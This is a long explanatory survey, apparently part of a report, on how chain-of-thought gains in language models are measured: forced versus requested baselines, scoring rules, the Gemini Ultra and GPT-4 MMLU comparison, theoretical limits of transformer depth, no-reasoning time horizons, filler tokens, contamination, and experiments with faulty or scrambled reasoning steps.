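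The correction didn't help on HotpotQA, where a name can run past 16 tokens without any reasoning and only 20% of the long answers contained a reasoning step. Chain of thought also added little, with a median gain of 0.7 points over the forced baseline, so small differences between the baselines were enough to reorder the models, but the reversals were minor. Once the larger models were included, 133 pairs had gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines, and only 4 of those reversed.

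### Forcing an answer can change it

The forced baseline keeps out written reasoning but puts the model in an unusual position. Lei and colleagues began four models' replies with "The answer is" and an open box. Some replies put working inside the box, some left it empty or unclosed, and some gave an answer, reasoned about it and then gave another. The researchers scored only the first boxed answer. Average accuracy on open-ended mathematics was 32.8%, compared with 83.8% for ordinary replies with thinking off.

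Much of that drop probably came from losing written reasoning that had helped. But on the yes-or-no questions, when models were simply told to answer without reasoning, only 0.12% of replies contained a visible step. Starting the reply for them still lowered accuracy by a further 9.3 points. There was almost no written reasoning left to remove, so the forced opening itself probably caused this loss. An evaluator who subtracted this lower score from the chain-of-thought score would overstate the gain from written reasoning.

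Forcing a direct answer can also raise a score. When asked to answer MATH-500 questions directly, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote long answers to only 4% of them and scored 36.2%. When Ariel and colleagues forced direct answers by writing the start of each reply, its accuracy rose to 50.7%. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting was therefore larger when measured against the requested answers, and spontaneous reasoning cannot be the reason. The team concluded that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning.

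Cutting replies short lowers scores much more when the evaluator doesn't start the answer for the model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, limited Qwen3-8B to 16 tokens on GSM8K and recorded an accuracy of 1.4%, because every reply hit the limit. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2%. The same model scored 25.9% in Ariel and colleagues' forced baseline, which also allowed 16 tokens but started the reply inside the answer box. Accuracy under a length limit alone mostly measures whether the model reached its answer before the cutoff.

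Even a generous token limit can lower the score a model gets with reasoning. With its built-in thinking switched on, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had not finished its reply by the 30,720-token limit on 42% of GSM8K questions, and the researchers counted those replies as wrong. It scored 55.3%, versus 96.3% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

An evaluator can't build a forced baseline for models like Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which don't let users begin the model's reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning settings from low to maximum, with no off setting. Evaluators can still use a requested baseline, but if the model reasons before its visible reply, a short answer doesn't show that it answered directly.

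### Scoring rules can create a gain

Strict scoring accepts a correct answer only in the required format, while content scoring accepts it in any format. If a model follows the format more often in one condition than in the other, strict scoring turns that difference into an apparent gain or loss. Ariel and colleagues checked 215 replies that strict scoring had marked wrong and content scoring had marked right, and human raters judged 98.1% of them correct.

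Three of the larger models show how far the gain can move:

| Model and benchmark | Over requested, strict | Over requested, content | Over forced, strict | Over forced, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, GSM8K | 40.8 | 38.8 | 61.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, GSM8K | 85.4 | 56.8 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, BIG-Bench Hard | 42.3 | 20.5 | 69.1 | 26.4 |

Llama's gain depends on the baseline but hardly on the scorer. It gave long answers to 41% of questions in the requested condition, which reduced its measured gain by about 20 points. Qwen usually left out the box when asked for an answer alone, so strict scoring added nearly 29 points to its gain over the requested baseline. DeepSeek's problem appeared mainly in the forced condition, where it often filled the box with something the strict rule didn't accept, such as an option's text without its letter. Its forced accuracy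 was 19.8% under strict scoring and 65.8% under content scoring, so most of its 69-point gain comes from formatting.

Format can also make worked examples look more useful than they are. On BIG-Bench Hard, five-shot prompting raised requested accuracy by 21.7 points under strict scoring but by only 1.4 under content scoring, because the models had mostly learned from the examples to put their answers in the box.

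Even a lenient rule for extracting answers can pick the wrong one. Verma applied three rules to one saved set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K replies. The score was 90.4% when the rule took the last number, 87.9% when it took the number after a required marker, and 54.6% when it looked for loose phrases or an equals sign. A chain of thought contains many numbers and equals signs, so a loose rule can easily pick up an intermediate result.

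Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tried five rules for extracting answers from the output of five reasoning models. The rules ranked the models differently on MMLU, and the strictest put Qwen3-8B above Qwen3-32B. The researchers then gave each model its own chain of thought and asked it to state the answer again. This raised Qwen3-32B's score from 82.1% under its best rule to 87.1%, and restored the expected order by size. However, the extra call gives the model another chance to answer, and the new answer sometimes differs from the one in its original reply. An evaluator who did this only for chain-of-thought replies would give them an advantage over direct answers.

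When the true difference is small, the choice of scorer can determine whether chain of thought appears to help. *Chains That See, Answers That Don't* (2026) compares chain of thought with direct answers on questions about videos. For a 32-billion-parameter model, chain of thought lowered accuracy by 2.0 points under a permissive scorer and raised it by 3.1 points under a strict one.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

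Testing two models under different conditions can also distort the comparison between them. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, gave Gemini Ultra's score on MMLU as 90.04%. This made it the first model to pass the benchmark's estimate of human expert performance, 89.8%. The report listed the previous best as GPT-4's 86.4%.

GPT-4 had achieved that score with five examples in the prompt. Gemini Ultra instead generated 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed on an answer, the evaluators used it. Otherwise, they used a single direct answer. They set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using a validation set.

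The report also contains the figures for a like-for-like comparison:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single direct answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought, with direct answer as fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 was 2.7 points ahead with five examples, and Gemini Ultra was 2.8 points ahead with the longer procedure. The headline comparison used Ultra's score from the longer procedure and GPT-4's score with five examples, which gave Ultra a lead of 3.6 points.

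Using the 32 chains of thought alone raised Ultra's score only from 84.0% to 85.0%. Falling back to the direct answer when the chains disagreed added another 5 points. GPT-4's whole improvement came from the 32 chains, and the fallback added nothing.

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, then applied its own procedure to GPT-4. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports that GPT-4 reached 89.1% with five combined calls per question, 89.56% with 20, and 90.10% with 31 and an added set of simpler prompts. Changes in prompting and sampling had raised GPT-4's score by 3.7 points, slightly more than the gap Google had reported between the two models.

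## How much can models solve without writing anything, and what does writing add?

Leading models now solve a large share of benchmark questions without writing any steps, and newer models solve more. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 90.6% when it could reason in writing first. Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of what appears to be the same set when answering immediately. Written steps help most when a problem needs a long series of operations that each depend on the previous result.

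### Why writing can add ability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text through a stack of layers. A transformer runs the text so far through the stack once to produce each token. Each layer uses only what the layers below it have computed, so a model with 40 layers performs about 40 sequential rounds of computation before it produces a token. A longer prompt allows more computation within each round, because every layer processes all positions in parallel, but it doesn't add rounds.

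Writing gives a model more rounds of computation. Each new token becomes part of the input, so the next pass through its layers can use that result without working it out again. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the network's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the number of steps it writes.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and a model has to follow three instructions:

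- swap the first two cups, which gives B A C D E;
- move the last cup to the front, which gives E B A C D;
- swap the second and fourth cups, which gives E C A B D.

A model that writes down the row after each instruction only has to make one move at a time, however long the list is, while one that must name the final row at once has to combine all the moves inside its layers. It has to keep the moves in order, because making the second move first would end in A C B E D. A sum is easier in this respect because the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

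Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five items. Only the models that wrote the running result did well. Those models had also seen more information in training, so the team trained others to predict the same running results without being able to write them down and read them back. These models didn't solve the task, which suggests that the writing itself made the difference.

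The number of moves a network can track without writing depends on its depth. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, used a similar task with 60 possible states. Networks with two, four and eight layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 moves in a single pass. A network can track more than one move per layer because it can merge neighbouring moves into one, all along the list at the same time. With written steps, four-layer models solved every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced those steps with meaningless tokens, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the rate for guessing.

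### What the proofs establish

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what transformers can compute as the number of written steps grows with the length of the input:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a network can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds (the class TC⁰) |
| Logarithmic (about 10 for 1,000 tokens of input) | At most slightly more |
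| In proportion to the input | Any process that moves between a fixed set of states, such as the cups |
| Polynomial (for example, the square of the input length) | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

Researchers could not find a concrete reasoning problem for which it would help to write a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the problem's length. A few written steps may therefore add little on a very long problem.

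Feng and colleagues proved a similar result for two kinds of school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't answer these problems directly at every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. But a transformer of fixed size, with four or five layers, can solve them if it writes out the full solution. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can evaluate any logical circuit with T gates in T written steps, by computing one gate per step and writing down the result.

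The proofs that writing is necessary rest on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. Some also assume a slightly idealised transformer. More importantly for evaluators, the proofs concern problems that grow without bound. A GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps, so the theory doesn't rule out a deep network solving it in one pass.

The proofs also show only that suitable networks exist, and training may not find them. In one of He and colleagues' easier tasks, a shallow network could in principle identify the final state every time, but the models they trained without written steps got only a quarter right on sequences of 128 updates. Large models can fall short even with written steps, which in theory can handle any number of updates. When the team described a series of rotations in words to Qwen3-32B and let it reason in full, it gave the correct final position 62% of the time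 after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without its chain of thought, it was right at most 3% of the time.

### Measuring silent ability in minutes

*Think Fast*, which Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors published in June 2026, is the largest test of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise it in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The test covered 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, knowledge and other subjects. Prompts and restrictions on the output kept the models from writing any reasoning before their answers.

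The team measured each question by how long a person takes to answer it with pencil, paper and a calculator. They had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a ln t + b))

Here t is the human time, p(t) is the chance that the model answers correctly, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The model's time horizon is the t at which p(t) is one half, or ln t = −b/a.

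GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes, meaning it correctly answered about half of the questions that take people that long. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. An earlier estimate of the doubling time, for models that could write out their reasoning on software tasks, was 182 days. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. The two estimates use different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

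Because many of the human times were guesses, the team also measured each question's difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve it. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could solve questions without writing anything that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days.

Memorisation could make the horizon too long, since some questions test recall and a model may already know an answer that takes a person several minutes to work out. Ward and colleagues think the many reasoning-heavy questions keep this effect small. Requiring immediate answers could make the horizon too short, because reasoning models rarely have to answer this way and may do worse under an unfamiliar restriction. Forced baselines have the same problem. The team treats its figures as a lower bound on what models can do without writing.

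The estimate for GPT-5.5 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is even less certain. A September 2026 follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes. Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in that test, which left too few hard questions to fit the curve. The plain fit gave two and a half hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks, and assuming Astra would fail all of them, reduced the result to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks with little variation in Astra's results lowered it to 9 minutes.

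Even on the 19-minute estimate, Astra's success rate reaches 80% only on questions that take people about a minute and a half. The rate falls so gradually on longer questions because difficulty depends on much more than time. Astra solved 77% of the competition problems but only 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are grids of numbers with arithmetic clues.

### Extra tokens that contain no reasoning

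Part of the benefit of a chain of thought could come from its length alone. Researchers test this by putting filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The filler gives the network more positions at which to compute but contains no intermediate results.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that writing dots before the answer can help a model solve some kinds of problem. They gave a small transformer a list of digit pairs and asked whether any three of them had first digits that add up to a multiple of ten and second digits that do too. The pairs 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. The network learned to solve the task perfectly with the dots but failed without them.

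Dots help here because the network can check many combinations at once. One dot's position can add the first two pairs while another adds the first and third, and the final position can then check for a match. Dots would not help in the same way with a long series of cup moves, where later steps depend on earlier results. He and colleagues describe this as filler adding width but not depth.

Pfau and colleagues also found that the skill was hard to learn. Their network learned to use the dots only when its training included examples that broke the task into parallel parts. Ordinary step-by-step solutions were not enough. In earlier tests, the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks.

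Newer models do gain from it, without special training. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests. The prompt contained ten solved examples, and Greenblatt began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that it would answer without writing steps first.

| Condition | Accuracy of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 45% |
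| Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer | 51% |
| Problem stated five times | 51% |
| Up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning | 90.6% |

The 6-point gain from filler is small but far too consistent to be chance. Changing how the prompt described the numbers made almost no difference, and dots and nonsense Latin worked about as well as counting, which suggests that the extra text doesn't help merely by signaling to the model that the question deserves care. Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and it is unclear whether filler helps with anything else in them.

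*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports similar gains for two open-weight models. On questions that require adding two remembered facts, 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%, and 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's from 21.1% to 24.1%. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, which fits the explanation that models use the extra positions to compute. A transformer processes text from left to right, so it cannot work on a question before reaching it.

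Filler doesn't help on every task. Counting to 500 raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 12 points on competition mathematics and by about 4 on GPQA Diamond. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, counting to just 10 lowered it by 14 points.

### When a high score without steps suggests contamination

Greenblatt built a new problem set because the familiar ones looked contaminated. On MATH and on past papers from two American competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of problems right without writing any steps, and its success rate was unrelated to their difficulty.

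Accuracy on the new set fell steadily as problems got harder. This should happen if a model works out its answers, particularly if it has only a fixed number of rounds of computation. It should not happen if the model has memorized them, since the answer to a hard problem is no longer than the answer to an easy one. When the prompt repeated each problem five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a good high-school competitor three to four minutes.

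The lack of a relationship between score and difficulty does not prove contamination by itself. The difficulty ratings came from Opus 4.5 and may be wrong, and a strong model can score near 100% on both easy and hard problems because all of them are easy for it, as Astra does on plain arithmetic. Here, the comparison with the new set makes contamination much more likely, since Opus 4.5 scored only 45% on problems that were mostly easier than AIME's. Evaluators can test for memorisation more directly by changing the problems or writing new ones.

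Evaluators have to check each model separately for signs that it has memorised answers. Qwen3-32B solved none of the AIME problems that He and colleagues gave it with an empty chain of thought, so it evidently hadn't memorised their answers in a form it could produce immediately.

Contamination of this kind raises the score but can shrink the CoT gain. If Opus 4.5 gets 85% of MATH problems right from memory, writing can add at most 15 points. On the new problems, writing added about 45 points. An evaluator who saw only the smaller gain on MATH might conclude that the model no longer needs written steps.

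### How the split changes from model to model

Of Opus 4.5's 90.6% score on Greenblatt's problems, roughly 45 points come from problems it could solve by answering immediately, another 6 from problems it could solve with filler, and 40 from problems that required written reasoning. This breakdown assumes that writing out reasoning rarely makes the model fail a problem it could otherwise solve. It also doesn't show how the model reached its answers when it wrote out steps, and the model may well use those steps even on problems it could have solved without them.

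He and colleagues divided scores on MATH-500 in a similar way, by letting four reasoning models finish their chains of thought and then replacing the text with filler. The models, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest did best. The written steps added another 52 to 60 points. Larger models solved more problems without the written steps, but their total scores were also higher, so they gained about as much from writing as smaller ones did.

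A total score can't go above 100%, so the part that needs writing must eventually shrink on any fixed benchmark. The follow-up on Astra lists accuracy without written steps for it and GPT-5.5:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM1K) | 84% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Patterns in coloured grids (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
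| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

The competition set has 897 problems and is labeled "ryan_math", so it is probably Greenblatt's set without the ten examples. With filler, Astra scored nearly 90% on it, about the score that Opus 4.5 needed 12,000 tokens of reasoning to reach. On the word problems, written steps could add at most 3 points for Astra, whereas they added 30 points or more for 2022 models on GSM8K. On Sudoku and KenKen, written steps could still add many points.

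Astra's reasoning can't be turned off, so the researchers chose the lowest setting, told the model to give the answer as its first token, and checked that OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. They had used a different prompt for GPT-5.5, which may account for some of the difference between the two models.

Memorised test questions might also account for some of it. To check, Subramani wrote 24 new prompts, most of them questions that chain several facts together, and gave them to Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One requires a model to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in that surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts and Sol in 30%. When the question described Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. Astra's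 fell to 62% when the question also identified the river only by a city on it, and to 20% when it identified that city only as the birthplace of a named physicist. Neither model ever decoded a short cipher.

The questions were new, so memorised answers probably don't explain Astra's lead, although each answer still relies on remembered facts. The falling scores also suggest a limit on how many steps Astra can do without writing. Subramani points out that someone who knew all the facts could answer such questions in under two minutes, far less than the horizon estimate of 15 to 40 minutes. So a single time horizon can greatly overstate what a model can do when each step depends on the last.

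Why Astra improved so much is an open question. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses recurrent depth, which runs text through some layers more than once before producing a token. Raschka explains that this adds hidden computation, as extra layers would. But *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as putting the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Subramani suspects that reusing layers helps more than this figure implies, because a model that has just recalled one fact can use the layers that recall facts again. If so, the number of layers alone is a poor guide to how much a model can work out before it writes anything.

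## Does it matter what the written steps say?

Worked examples in a prompt can contain nonsense and still produce most of the gain from chain of thought, because the model usually writes sound steps of its own. In one set of experiments, small models learned to solve mazes while writing steps that belonged to a different maze, although a larger pretrained model got no such benefit. A model that reads a finished solution can often find the answer even in scrambled text.

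People often cite these results together as evidence that the content of a chain of thought doesn't matter, but they come from different kinds of experiment. A researcher can:

- put faulty worked examples in the prompt and let the model write its own steps;
- train a model on faulty steps;
- scramble a finished solution before a model reads it;
- put an error into the steps a model is writing and see whether its answer changes.

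Putting errors into a model's own steps tests whether its answer causally depends on those steps, which is a separate question from whether bad examples or bad training data do any harm.

### Taking the worked solution apart

Wei and colleagues varied the eight examples in their original prompt to find out which part of a worked solution was needed. One version gave only an equation before each answer. Another gave a row of dots as long as the equation, so that the model would write something without content. A third gave the answer first and the full solution after it. The table shows the LaMDA model's accuracy on GSM8K, on an easier set of word problems called MAWPS, and on joining the last letters of the words in a name ("Lady Gaga" gives "ya").

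| What the examples showed | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% | 77.5% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 7.2% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 43.6% | 0.0% |

The answer-first version is the most informative because it tests whether reading worked solutions is enough for the model to use the right knowledge. Its examples contained the same kind of worked solutions, but accuracy didn't rise. The steps helped only when the model wrote them before its answer.

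Equations alone helped on the easier problems but not on GSM8K, where the model had trouble turning a story into an equation in one go. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which uses the number of minutes as if it were points and also gets the sum wrong, since the left side equals 9. When it wrote out the steps, it calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 for the second 20 minutes and added the first 4 points to get the correct total of 9.

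The dots gave no benefit on any of these tasks, though some newer models do gain a little from filler.

### Examples with wrong steps

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) changed the content of the steps in the prompt's worked examples. Their main model, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM, scored 10.1% on GSM8K with direct answers and 27.4% with ordinary worked examples. It still scored 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers in the examples, and 24.4% when the equations were wrong, such as 5 + 3 = 7. Reducing the steps to equations alone eliminated the gain.

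"Text and Patterns: For Effective Chain of Thought, It Takes Two to Tango" concludes that the written steps show a model which symbols to copy into the output, and may not teach it how to solve the problem.

One of their own tasks doesn't fit this well. The model had to judge whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible, for example that the basketball player Jamal Murray "was perfect from the line". Good examples raised accuracy from 71.1% to 93.7%. When the examples assigned activities to the wrong sport, accuracy fell to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing. The model had evidently picked up something from the examples' content that made its answers worse.

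In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) pointed out that many of these altered examples were still correct, because the questions had changed to match. If Shawn starts with α toys, a solution in Greek letters is valid algebra. So they wrote examples whose steps did not lead to the answer. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

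They also tested examples with the steps out of order, and examples with steps about a different subject and different numbers, such as how long Patricia wants her hair to be. These are the results on 800 GSM8K questions:

| Worked examples | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% | 51.5% | 64.4% |
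| Steps out of order | 23.1% | 31.0% | 64.2% |
| Steps about something else | 11.0% | 16.2% | 64.5% |

The researchers reported that prompts with invalid steps kept 80% to 90% of the performance. This overstates the effect of those steps, because it includes the 15.4% that text-davinci-002 scored without any steps. Valid examples added 33.1 points to that score and invalid ones added 24.1, which is still about 73% of the gain.

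With text-davinci-002, examples whose steps were unrelated to their questions led to lower scores than examples with no steps. The researchers read 20 of the chains the model wrote and found that 15 had strayed from the question, often to common subjects such as cats and dogs. The model copied the irrelevance of the examples' steps but not their bad logic. Neither flaw affected Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had already trained on written solutions to this kind of problem.

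These experiments covered only a few fairly easy tasks, so Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tested the same idea on BIG-Bench Hard with OpenAI's Codex model. One of their invalid examples stated that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. On average, Codex scored almost as well with invalid examples as with valid ones, and better with either than when it answered directly. The team also found previously unnoticed mistakes in the published "valid" examples for at least three of the tasks, though those examples had still worked. One gave −61 × −3 as 123 instead of 183.

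The result comes from a single model, and the invalid examples were not entirely wrong. The one for logical expressions began with a correct reminder about the order of operations.

### What the faulty examples show

Critics of chain of thought take these results to mean that form and familiar patterns produce the gains. If a wrong solution helps nearly as much as a right one, correct logic can't be the main reason for the improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that there is "questionable evidence" that the gains come from logical reasoning skills.

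One reply is that the model uses the examples in the prompt as a guide to format. From them it picks up that it should write steps, keep them relevant to the question and put them in order. It already learned how to do the arithmetic in training.

The models' written steps support this reply. Wang and colleagues found that when text-davinci-002 answered correctly after seeing invalid examples, its steps were almost always valid. Its wrong answers contained the same kinds of mistakes as those it gave after valid examples. A model that had imitated the invalid reasoning in the chocolate example would have failed nearly every question, since choosing the stray 6 requires already knowing that the answer is 39.

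Other experiments support this. Kojima and colleagues gave a model worked examples from a commonsense quiz and then tested it on mathematics. The examples helped substantially when both sets were multiple choice, and much less when the mathematics questions needed a number. In both cases the model did better when it was given only the instruction to think step by step, without examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that worked examples no longer improve the mathematical reasoning of strong models, which tend not to use the examples' content. The examples mainly bring the output into the expected format.

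The faulty examples are good evidence that a model learns little about reasoning from a handful of demonstrations. They are almost no evidence about whether the steps the model writes itself need to be right, because those steps were mostly right. Evaluators should be careful not to present a few-shot score as evidence that the model learned to reason from the examples.

The critics could still be partly right, because experiments with faulty examples can't distinguish completing a familiar template from a more general skill. A model that was only completing a template would also write valid steps, and its chains would look just like the ones Wang and colleagues read. Wang and colleagues also worry that if the examples define the task, a model that sees eight invalid solutions and writes a valid one has ignored its instructions.

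### Training on steps from the wrong problem

The reply to the critics relies on the model's own steps being sound. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where they weren't, using small models trained from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 maze. The steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and always tries the most promising one next. Each line of its log records a square it has added to the list or finished with. A program can therefore check a model's log line by line, which is rarely possible with ordinary prose.

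One model trained on half a million mazes with their correct logs and paths. Another trained on the same mazes and paths, but with each log taken from another maze. A third trained on the mazes and paths without logs. The team repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 mazes with the logs written in English.

| Model | Test mazes | No log | Correct log | Another maze's log |
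|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| | Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Same type as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| | Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| | Caves with loops | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

The small model trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log in testing. Its logs would start from the wrong square or pass through a wall, but its final path was still correct 83.3% of the time. When the team trained another pair of models on a different type of maze, the gap was much wider, with 89.1% for the model trained on swapped logs and 56.2% for the one trained on correct logs. The 33-point gap shrank to 22 points when they retrained both models from a different random starting point, and to 30 when they shuffled the logs differently. Further training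 that rewarded correct solutions raised the first swapped-log model to 99.5%, but it still never wrote a valid log.

This is much stronger evidence for the critics than any result from faulty prompts, because the model's own steps are wrong by a strict test, yet writing them is still associated with far higher scores than writing none.

It is less clear why the steps help. The extra tokens may let the network do more computation, as filler can. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the text may work like an addition to the prompt, making the problem more like what the model saw in training. As they swapped a larger share of the logs, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%, so they argue that consistent logs matter more than correct ones. A log that is meaningless to a person could also contain something the network can use. The team claims only that steps don't have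 to mean what they appear to mean, though they sometimes may.

The Qwen results are a reason not to extend the finding to ordinary language models. Training on swapped logs raised Qwen's accuracy on familiar mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%, which is why Valmeekam and colleagues call the results largely consistent with those of the small models. But training on paths alone raised it to 99.7%. Compared with paths alone, swapped logs lowered accuracy on four of the five types of test maze and raised it by half a point on the other. Correct logs added 21 points on the mazes with long corridors. The researchers suspect that Qwen's earlier training had included mazes and that it only needed to learn the answer format.

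Studies of other tasks also find that the content of training steps matters. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that clean steps substantially improved accuracy on school mathematics problems unlike those in training. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), researchers damaged the long solutions they used for training. Changing details inside the steps did fairly little harm. Shuffling the steps sharply reduced accuracy, even though the model still wrote long answers full of the usual reasoning words. Inserting extra steps reduced accuracy to the untrained model's level or below.

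These results may conflict with the maze experiment less than they seem to. A log from another maze still records an orderly search from start to finish, whereas shuffled steps don't form a coherent solution to any problem.

Models can also learn from solutions that end in the wrong answer. *Shape of Thought* (2025) argues that this is because such solutions usually contain many correct steps that a model can reuse. A researcher who labels solutions by their final answers alone will overestimate how much bad reasoning the model has learned from.

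### Scrambling a finished solution

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had one model write a full solution. They then scrambled the solution, placed it in the context of a second model (or the same one again) and asked for the final answer. They shuffled whole sentences in some runs, and individual words or three-word blocks in others.

The table shows results for one pairing of models on 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions and on MATH-Hard, a set of difficult math problems without answer options.

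| What the second model read | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Full solution | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Sentence order made almost no difference in any of the eight pairings. Even unordered words kept 57% of the benefit on MMLU-Pro and 41% on MATH-Hard.

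To test whether the second model just looked for a line like "the answer is C", Wang and Wei removed every sentence that declared an answer. This cut between 3% and 11% of the words, and accuracy fell by at most about half a point. When they cut the solutions short from the end, accuracy fell steadily instead of collapsing at the point where the conclusion disappeared. Replacing words from the correct option with words from a wrong one also lowered accuracy, but the model chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time.

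Another control used Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of about the same length. These gave almost no benefit, so text on the right subject isn't enough. Wang and Wei conclude that a finished solution helps mainly because of its words and which words are next to each other, and much less because of the overall progression of the argument.

That is a reasonable conclusion about reading, but it doesn't show that a model could have written the steps in any order. In the problem about Natalia's clips, a model writes that 48 / 2 = 24 and then that 48 + 24 = 72. If someone swaps these two sentences or deletes "The answer is 72", the solution still contains the 72, which the model got by first working out the 24. A scrambled solution therefore still contains results that a model computed in order, unlike a Wikipedia article.

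Longer chains give similar results. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that shuffling the lines of a reasoning model's chain barely reduced accuracy. With every word shuffled, DeepSeek-V3.1 still got 89.7% on the 2025 AIME competition and GPT-OSS-120B got 62.2%, both well above their scores without the chain. These scores measure how much useful information remains in a finished solution after shuffling, and don't imply that a model could solve AIME problems by writing words in random order.

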